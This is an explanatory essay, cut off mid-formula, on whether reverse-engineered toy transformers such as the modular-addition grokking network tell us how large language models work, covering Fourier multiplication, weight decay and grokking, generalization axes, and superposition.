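# Do reverse-engineered toy networks tell us how large language models work?

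## What is a clean algorithmic case study, and what would it mean for it to generalize?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The people who run the training pick the examples and the loss, but they have to work out afterwards what procedure the finished network follows. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared this work to reverse engineering a compiled program back to its source code.

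Researchers have had their most complete reverse-engineering successes with very small networks. A small algorithmic network, or toy model, has one or a few layers, and researchers train it from scratch on a single, exactly defined task. A pretrained language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a large and varied body of text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that we neither understand how neural networks work nor reliably control what they do. Whether the successes with small networks help with either problem depends on what those successes consist of.

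### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of these networks are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, and its embedding, a look-up table, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the sequence then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each component of the network takes that vector as input and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Since the stream is a sum, the final result can be split into contributions from separate components, which is a large part of why transformers can be reverse-engineered at all.

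Those components are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, sets the negative values to zero (in the simplest version), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output. The higher an output's logit, the higher its probability.

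A network's weights are fixed after training, while its activations, the intermediate values such as neuron outputs and residual-stream vectors, change with the input. A researcher can examine the weights directly, run inputs through the network and record the activations, or do both.

The field's other two basic terms, feature and circuit, come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of networks that classify images. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Zoom In* identifies features with directions in the space of a layer's activations, rather than simply with neurons, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Barez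 and colleagues now also require that changing a feature change the behaviour it correlates with.

That demand is why interventions matter. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the network's computation to see what depends on it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another and measure the effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what such experiments can establish, using a language model's refusals of harmful requests as an example. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

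### Addition modulo 113

The standard case study is addition on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer to take inputs of the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and output their sum modulo 113. The network has one layer, a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It has roughly 226,000 weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

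Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training pairs quickly and failed on the others until, after around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and in this network it depends on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights. The algorithm in the finished network is Fourier multiplication. It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, in four steps:

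1. The embedding replaces a with the pair $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for b. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Each number now sits at an angle on a circle. The network needs no general grasp of sines for this, only a table with 113 entries.

2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values in pairs and combine the products, which adds the two angles. Write $\alpha$ for the angle of a and $\beta$ for the angle of b, so that $\alpha+\beta$ is the angle of their sum:

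$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices turn the result back by the angle of c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Since a full turn ends where it began, the "modulo" requires no separate step.

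4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

Multiplication is most of the difficulty. Matrices can only scale and add activations, but here the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. (In step 3 the terms in c are constants, so they can be part of the weights.) Attention is one way to do this, because a head multiplies vectors by proportions, and both depend on the input. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four heads each form products at one frequency, while the other two seem mainly to enlarge the embedding.

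A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic visible. Take modulus 7 with a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 1. At the lowest frequency each unit is a seventh of a turn. The number 3 sits at about 154 degrees (cosine −0.901, sine 0.434) and 5 at about 257 degrees (cosine −0.223, sine −0.975). The cosine identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), or about 0.62, and the sine identity gives about 0.78. Those are the coordinates of the point at 51 degrees, which is where 1 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

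| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only about 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second frequency widens the gap to about 1.60. Part of that increase comes from the higher winning score, but the gap also grows as a share of that score, from 38% to 80%, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel next to it.

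The problem is far more severe with 113 candidates, because any single frequency leaves a gap of less than 0.002 between the right answer and the runner-up. For example, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so a network that adds the two waves rules it out. A candidate that is off by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so the network needs another frequency to lower its total score.

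### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues' first clue was periodicity. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding matrix, and found appreciable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they named the key frequencies.

Periodic weights might still serve some other algorithm, so the matrix that maps neurons to logits is stronger evidence. This 113-by-512 matrix could have held 113 independent patterns. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder had a norm under 0.55% of the whole. Step 3 of the algorithm uses exactly these ten patterns. They then measured the neurons' output along each of the ten corresponding directions and found that a single term, the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, accounted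 for between 93% and 98% of the variation. So the neurons do carry the sums of angles that step 2 should produce, along the directions that the output matrix uses.

The fit is looser at the level of single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explains over 85% of each one's variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

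Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network depends on this mechanism. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$. The absolute change is tiny because the network was already getting essentially everything right, but if a second mechanism outside those frequencies had been contributing to the answers, deleting it should have raised the loss. When they instead deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

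They also trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. All four learned Fourier multiplication, each using three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Other researchers have since found that networks can also solve the task with a different algorithm, called Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, credits Zhong and colleagues with discovering Pizza and with nicknaming the Fourier multiplication algorithm Clock.

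Researchers still use this case as a reference point. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measures the local geometry of the same five-frequency circuit. Explaining how training produces such a circuit has taken longer. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), earlier work had not given a conclusive end-to-end account of the learning process.

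### What made the case convenient

Nanda and colleagues knew the task function, which is what they had trained the network to compute, but not the learned mechanism, which is how the network computes it. Knowing the task function was a great help in finding the mechanism, because mathematicians already have a natural way to describe addition on a cycle, using waves and rotations. Even so, Nanda said on AXRP that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the account.

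The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run every one of them. This removes a worry that Joshi and colleagues raise about interventions on language models, that an effect measured on some prompts may not hold on others. For modular addition there are no others. (Running every input does not show that a circuit is the only correct description of the network, which is a separate problem.)

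The network also has just one task, modular addition. Every weight either contributes to that task or is left over from training, so researchers don't have to work out which of many abilities a neuron serves. Nanda and colleagues also simplified the design by leaving out layer normalization, a rescaling step that modern transformers normally apply before each component. This step makes the effect of one contribution depend on the size of all the others. Elhage and colleagues argue that it is mostly a nuisance that one can fold into neighbouring weights, but leaving it out still makes the network simpler to analyse.

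Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a single circuit solves their task, whereas larger models use larger and more numerous circuits on much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort. The measures of training progress they built from that analysis apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Four meanings of "it generalizes"

A case study generalizes if its finding about one network holds for others. This differs from the machine learning sense of the word, in which a network generalizes when it gets unseen examples right. People who ask whether a case study generalizes may have any of four claims in mind.

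Saying that a case study generalizes may mean that the same algorithm recurs in large language models. A pretrained language model that adds two numbers would then turn them into angles and add the angles, as the toy network does. On AXRP, Nanda proposed testing for this and said a positive result would be strong evidence for his "toy models good" hypothesis. He had some reason to expect one, since he had seen hints that a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary base-10 addition also relies on only a few frequencies.

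People who say a case study generalizes may mean that the same methods work on other networks. Researchers could multiply weight matrices together, look for a basis in which the result is sparse, and confirm their interpretation with ablations, even if they found a quite different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* provides an example in small networks, where modular multiplication needs a different set of waves than modular addition but can be analyzed with much the same methods.

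People who say a case study generalizes may mean that the same general concepts apply, such as features as directions, circuits, or the residual stream as a sum of contributions. Elhage and colleagues had a similar hope when they began with the simplest transformers. They wanted to discover patterns and frameworks that researchers could later apply to larger models. The concepts could prove useful throughout a language model even if it never does addition.

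Or they may mean that researchers could, with enough effort, explain a large language model as fully as they have explained the modular addition network. This is by far the most ambitious of the four claims, and the case study supports it least. Nanda acknowledged in the interview that critics accuse the field of cherry-picking, and called his own grokking work "incredibly toy and neat and algorithmic". He thought the evidence at that time was consistent with the methods working well up to some level of difficulty and failing completely beyond it. Barez and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still list incomplete explanations and poor scaling among the main limitations of mechanistic analysis.

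One of these claims can be true without the others. Finding Fourier multiplication in a language model would settle the question of recurrence for one narrow skill, but it would reveal almost nothing about how much of the rest of the network anyone could explain. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it then. By 2023 Nanda could report that these heads appear in every transformer he and his colleagues had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a mechanism from a tiny network can recur in a big one. But those tiny networks were trained on ordinary text, so the result does not show that we can learn anything about language models from a network trained only on modular addition.

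In 2020, Olah and colleagues stated the strong form of the recurrence claim, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, and called it universality. They offered it as speculation, with anecdotal support from image models. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over from model to model and researchers have to learn others anew for each model.

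### Five ways for a mechanism to match

Even the claim that "the same algorithm recurs" is vaguer than it looks, because two networks can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might hold for another:

- functional: parts of both models do the same job
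- positional: those parts sit in similar places, for instance in the middle layers
- developmental: they appear at similar points in training
- relational: they interact with other parts in similar ways
- configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations

Trott regards the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the others as additional ways to describe how alike they are. The five modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues show why the distinctions are useful. The networks match functionally because they all use Fourier multiplication. Their development matches only partly. All five had finished memorizing the training pairs by about 1,400 passes through the data, but the general algorithm formed at different times. Their frequencies also differ, so a claim such as "the network uses frequency 14" would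 fail on the next training run.

To try the axes on language models, Trott chose about the simplest behaviour an attention head can have. A 1-back head attends to the immediately preceding token. Trott used Pythia, a family of English language models with public snapshots from training, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differ only in random seed. Trott ran sentences from ten short stories through every version at 16 points in training and recorded the share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token.

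The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves for different sizes reached 0.95. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and agreement between models of different sizes was low.

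The developmental result has solid support from 36 models, but Trott identified the heads only by where their attention went and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions, a limitation Trott acknowledges. The experiment therefore leaves out the functional axis, which Trott considers the most important.

Trott also answers the objection that such simple heads, in such closely related models, make for an easy test. Trott replies that the test was meant to be easy, because if findings do not carry over even here, there is little hope for harder cases. By that standard, generalizing from modular addition to language models is a hard case. Two seeds of Pythia have the same design and training text, whereas a modular addition network and a pretrained language model differ in size, data and task.

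## Why does the training recipe produce such clean solutions?

They also differ in how researchers train them. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set (30% of the pairs, or about 3,830) in each update of the weights. Each update was therefore one epoch, or full pass through the training data, and they ran 40,000 epochs. They used AdamW, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. AdamW shrinks every weight by the product of those two numbers, here 0.1%, in each update. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, that weight therefore halves about every 700 epochs.

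### The three phases of training

By tracking how much the network relied on its key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

- Memorization (up to epoch 1,400): the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): training loss stays flat and the network still fails on unseen pairs, so from outside nothing seems to happen. Inside, it gradually switches from memorized answers to Fourier multiplication, and its weights shrink overall.
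- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): weight decay removes the memorized material, performance on unseen pairs jumps, and the embedding and output matrices quickly concentrate on a few frequencies.

So the general circuit exists well before the jump in accuracy. At epoch 9,000, the network already contains Fourier multiplication, mixed with a lot of leftovers from earlier training. Cleanup lasts 4,600 epochs, long enough for an unsupported weight to shrink to about 1% of its size.

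None of this happened without regularization, a pressure toward simpler solutions. Without weight decay, the network memorized the training pairs and showed no sign of forming the general circuit. Dropout, which disables a random share of the neurons at each update, could replace weight decay. All three runs grokked with 20% of neurons disabled, and so did all three with 50%. An L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to exactly zero, never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this is because Fourier multiplication spreads its computation over many neurons, which an L1 penalty discourages.

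### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A network that already gets every training pair right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. If the right answer's logit leads all 112 others by 10, the loss is about 0.005. If it leads by 20, the loss is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The easiest way to widen the lead is to enlarge the weights, and weight decay pushes the other way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total that training minimizes as

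$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is its norm (overall size) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting weight from the less efficient to the more efficient one lowers the total.

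This explains grokking if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed look-up tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced the delayed improvement. When they made the general table less efficient, the improvement never came, and when both tables could be learned equally fast, there was no delay.

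A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example, so the weight norm it needs grows with the dataset. The general circuit, Fourier multiplication, needs the same norm whatever the dataset size. At some critical size the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favours the general circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorize, and found that the norm needed to reach the same logits grew with the dataset. It did not grow for networks that relied almost entirely on Fourier multiplication. However, results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

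The account also predicts a behavior that nobody had reported before. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if training continues on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero once the subset was small enough, and the threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. That fits the theory, in which the strength of decay affects how fast a network switches circuits but not which circuit it ends up using. They saw the same pattern on many other algorithmic tasks.

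Close to the critical size, the theory allows a mixture of both circuits, with partial accuracy on unseen pairs (semi-grokking). This was harder to show. Of the 200 networks Varma and colleagues trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended in this state, including one with 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. I think ungrokking is much stronger evidence, because the theory permits semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

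A different task gives some independent support. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1. The long delay before generalization appeared only when the training set had too few distinct integers. The threshold was near 500 for numbers written in base 6 but between 4,000 and 8,000 in base 8, where carries can travel across several digits. So the amount of data a network needs depends on both the task and how it is written.

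Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because others have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also pushes networks toward efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

### What weight decay removes

In the efficiency account, memorization and the general solution are two competing circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives a more detailed picture, in which the two share neurons. Its network has no attention, uses modulus 23, and trains on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.

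During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different rates. By the end of this phase, each neuron has one leading frequency plus noise from the others, which the paper calls a perturbed Fourier solution. This solution fits every training pair. It also gets (a, b) right whenever (b, a) was in the training data, because the network adds the two inputs together and their order doesn't affect the output. It fails completely on the remaining pairs.

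In the next stage, the loss keeps strengthening each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay prunes the rest, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. After about 10,000 steps the training loss is so close to zero that weight decay is nearly the only force left. It then removes the remaining noise very slowly. (The weights grow overall during the main improvement, whereas in the network of Nanda and colleagues they shrink, so even two toy networks on the same task do not match in every detail.)

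The paper also shows that a network trained on all 529 pairs again ends up with one frequency per neuron. For a simplified version with tiny initial weights and no weight decay, it proves that the frequency whose starting phases are best aligned outgrows the others. The proof covers only the early part of training, but it suggests that the task itself favours single-frequency neurons and that weight decay mostly corrects the effects of incomplete data.

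### How easily a run can go the other way

All five of the main networks that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked, but Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found grokking much less reliable in a transformer with only 11,856 weights. That network was briefly pretrained on text and then trained on small modular sums. Ootani counted a run as grokked if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs, and reported the share of random seeds that did.

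For addition modulo 10, that share was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Nanda and colleagues' recipe uses 1.0, but here that value stopped the network from learning anything, so a setting that works well for one toy network can be useless for another.

Ootani then kept the seed, data and starting weights fixed and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and so the rounding errors. Going from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the total that grokked only went from 74 to 81. Switching from CPU to GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with totals of 86 and 85. Rounding affected which seeds generalized but had no detectable effect on how many did. In Ootani's earlier single runs, thread count and GPUs had seemed to have large effects on grokking, but both effects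 disappeared with more seeds.

I don't think this shows that the modulo 113 result is a fluke. Ootani's runs had only a narrow gap between fitting and generalizing, and the thread experiment used a setting where most seeds fail anyway. Ootani leaves open whether larger models are as sensitive. But the learned mechanism may be less consistent than the usual case study implies, because the embeddings in this network did not form the familiar Fourier circle even when it generalized.

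### How language-model pretraining differs

Pretraining changes all three parts of the recipe: the data, the weight decay and the duration.

Most language models see most of their text about once. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition in a similar way, using fresh random examples at every step. Loss on training and unseen examples fell together, with no grokking. When they limited the network to 700 examples, grokking returned. Memorizing individual examples helps a model less when it rarely sees the same one twice, so it should have less of this kind of memorization to clean up.

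Weight decay is also usually much weaker. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) starts from a single-epoch recipe with a decay of 0.1, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) labels 1.0 "strong". These coefficients are only roughly comparable, because shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. At the toy network's learning rate, a decay of 0.1 would take about 7,000 updates to halve an unused weight. Developers also use weight decay for different reasons, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists as keeping the size of the weights stable and limiting overfitting and numerical problems.

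The gap closes when developers repeat data. In that setting, *Pre-training under infinite compute* finds that the best weight decay is 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports values as high as 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model. With strong decay, loss falls slowly at first and rapidly near the end. Training and validation loss fall together, so this is not grokking, though the late drop slightly resembles cleanup. A loss curve also can't show whether any circuit got cleaner.

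Long training produces the final cleanup in the toy networks only if the training loss gets so low that weight decay takes over. Text is never fully predictable, so a language model's loss stays well above zero and keeps influencing the weights until training stops. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden jump also requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. They say a language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

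### Does anything like grokking happen in pretraining?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten snapshots of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They found what they call local grokking, in which loss on one group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related benchmark questions rises later, at different times for different groups. They found no single moment when the model, having memorized most of its data, began to generalize. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss levelled off, the routes for different texts became more alike, which Li and colleagues interpret as a shift toward shared computation.

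I think this evidence is weak. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable, but they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, which earlier researchers might have called generalization. They also group benchmark questions by when the model starts to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself produces some of the sharp rise within each group. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the study had no validation split and that it fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so the effect may not come from pretraining alone.

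Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for that split. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred correct phrases such as "this sketch" to incorrect ones such as "this sketches". They then separated test items whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. In the 60-million-parameter models, the exposed items usually reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 training steps before the others, and random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. However, the five grammatical patterns they analysed were selected from a benchmark of 67, and one of the selection filters tested for the lag itself. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain words that are more common, which the random splits do not control for.

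Their most relevant result for cleanup suggests the opposite trend from the toy network. They took the difference between the model's activations on the correct and the incorrect sentence, and measured how many independent directions these differences occupied. The number was higher after the lag than early in training, whereas cleanup in the toy network concentrates the solution on fewer frequencies. The two measurements are not equivalent, but the result shows no sign of a grammatical rule being reduced to a few clean directions.

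### How much is the task and how much is the recipe?

The most useful evidence comes from runs in which Nanda and colleagues changed one part of the recipe or the modulus:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 60% or more of the pairs | Generalizes immediately, using Fourier multiplication |
| 10% or 20% of the pairs | No generalization within 40,000 epochs |
| No weight decay | Memorizes only |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | Generalizes, but the embeddings are not sparse in frequency |
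| Modulus 53 | No generalization at decay 1; groks at decay 5 |
| Modulus 401 | Generalizes immediately |

Given enough data, the task seems to mostly determine the algorithm. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of Fourier multiplication, whether or not it grokked. The clean solution also doesn't depend on the delay in grokking. In the runs trained on 60%, 70% and 90% of the pairs, a sum of cosines at the key frequencies explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. The 80% run was an exception, at 64%.

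Networks trained with dropout used the same algorithm but were considerably messier to read. With half their neurons disabled during training, they got essentially every answer right, and the same cosines explained 86% to 89% of their logits. But their embeddings were far less concentrated on a few frequencies, scoring about 0.2 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 is fully concentrated, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on the same task. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages redundancy and that these runs needed more training time.

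Some of the failed runs in the table may have needed more training. Twenty percent of the pairs is about 2,550, and Varma and colleagues used fewer in runs that generalized after millions of epochs. The modulus 53 runs may also have needed longer, since, under the efficiency account, stronger weight decay should only speed up the switch.

I think the task and the data mainly determine which algorithm the network learns, while weight decay and very long training explain much of the sparsity and the lack of leftover structure. Pretraining on fresh text can still favour general circuits, but it puts much less pressure on a model to remove the other structure around them.

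## Are small algorithmic networks readable because they have room to spare?

The modular addition network may also be easy to read because it is much bigger than it needs to be. A network with more dimensions than features can give each feature its own direction. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some features have to share, and a researcher who looks at one part of the network sees several of them at once.

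### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a network that does almost nothing. It squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then reconstructs the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column i of W is the direction assigned to feature i, b is a set of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

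When five equally important, rarely active features share two dimensions, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has length 1. The network reads a feature by projecting h onto that feature's direction, so if only the first feature is on, at full strength, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are interference, since those features are absent. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A small negative bias can cancel the 0.31 (cos 72°) from each of the two neighbours, and slightly longer vectors can restore the correct reading to 1.

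This works badly when two features are on together. If the first and third are both at full strength, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the second, which is off but lies between them, gets 0.62. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In the pentagon experiment each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so two or more were active together on about 2% of inputs. If each feature were active on 50% of inputs, that figure would rise to 81%.

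Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. When there are enough dimensions for every feature, the network can give each one its own perpendicular direction and avoid interference, so sharing directions has no benefit. When features outnumber dimensions but are active all the time, the network keeps the most important ones (two, in the two-dimensional case) and drops the rest. Sharing is worthwhile only when features are rare and a nonlinear step such as ReLU filters out some of the interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since made part of this rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that are tight when features are very rare.

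Superposition makes a network hard to read because no single measurement isolates a feature. In the pentagon, the first of the two coordinates changes with all five features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, like the image-model neuron for cats and cars, is called polysemantic. Without superposition, a researcher could find one feature's direction, remove it and search what is left for the others. But in the pentagon, removing one feature's direction also removes part of the other four.

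However, a network with room to spare can still have polysemantic neurons. Its features may not line up with individual neurons, or it may spread each feature over many neurons as a backup. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that dropout reduced the number of features in small networks by up to half, and they suggest that backup copies take up the space. This redundancy may be why the modular addition networks trained with dropout were messier, even though they had no more to store.

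### Counting directions in the modular addition network

The five key frequencies need only ten directions in a residual stream with 128 dimensions. Multiplying a's waves by b's waves gives four products per frequency, which is still only 20 in total.

Nearly every input also uses all ten directions, because the cosine of $w_k a$ is non-zero for every a from 0 to 112 and the sine is zero only when a is 0. If the directions overlapped much, the features would interfere constantly. The network therefore doesn't need superposition, and its features are active too often for superposition to work.

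There is even more room among the 512 neurons. Of these, 433 each mostly follow one frequency, and they form a separate group for each frequency. For example, the 44 neurons for k = 14 affect the logits almost entirely through two directions, the cosine and sine of that frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten output directions and discarded the other 502 dimensions of the neurons' output, the loss fell by half, so the network didn't need those dimensions. The remaining 79 neurons don't mostly follow one frequency, so spare room doesn't guarantee that every neuron has one clear role.

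### How crowded are language models?

A language model has to represent far more than ten features, and most of them are rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, whom language models have learned about even though each probably turns up less than once in a million tokens. Such features are ideal for superposition. Elhage and colleagues also argue that a language model without superposition would need many more neurons to perform as well, so giving it the toy network's spare room could take a lot more compute.

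Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and these models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular. They found that the models represent the whole vocabulary, with overlaps between rows, rather than representing the common tokens cleanly and neglecting the others. They call this strong superposition.

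The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m for a model of width m, which is about the smallest value possible when there are many more vectors than dimensions. At a width of 4,096, the root-mean-square overlap is about 0.016, compared with 0.61 in the pentagon. Each pair of features in a large model therefore interferes very little, but each feature has far more others to interfere with.

In Liu and colleagues' toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/m. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell at a similar rate, as $1/m^{0.91}$. This is weaker evidence than the overlaps, because other theories also predict a loss that falls as 1/m, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the part of the loss that comes from the transformer layers. The overlaps were measured only in the output matrix, so they don't show how many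 features the middle layers hold, and tokens are only a stand-in for features such as "this sentence is sarcastic".

To count features inside a model, Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They took each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and calculated

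$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = F/N$$

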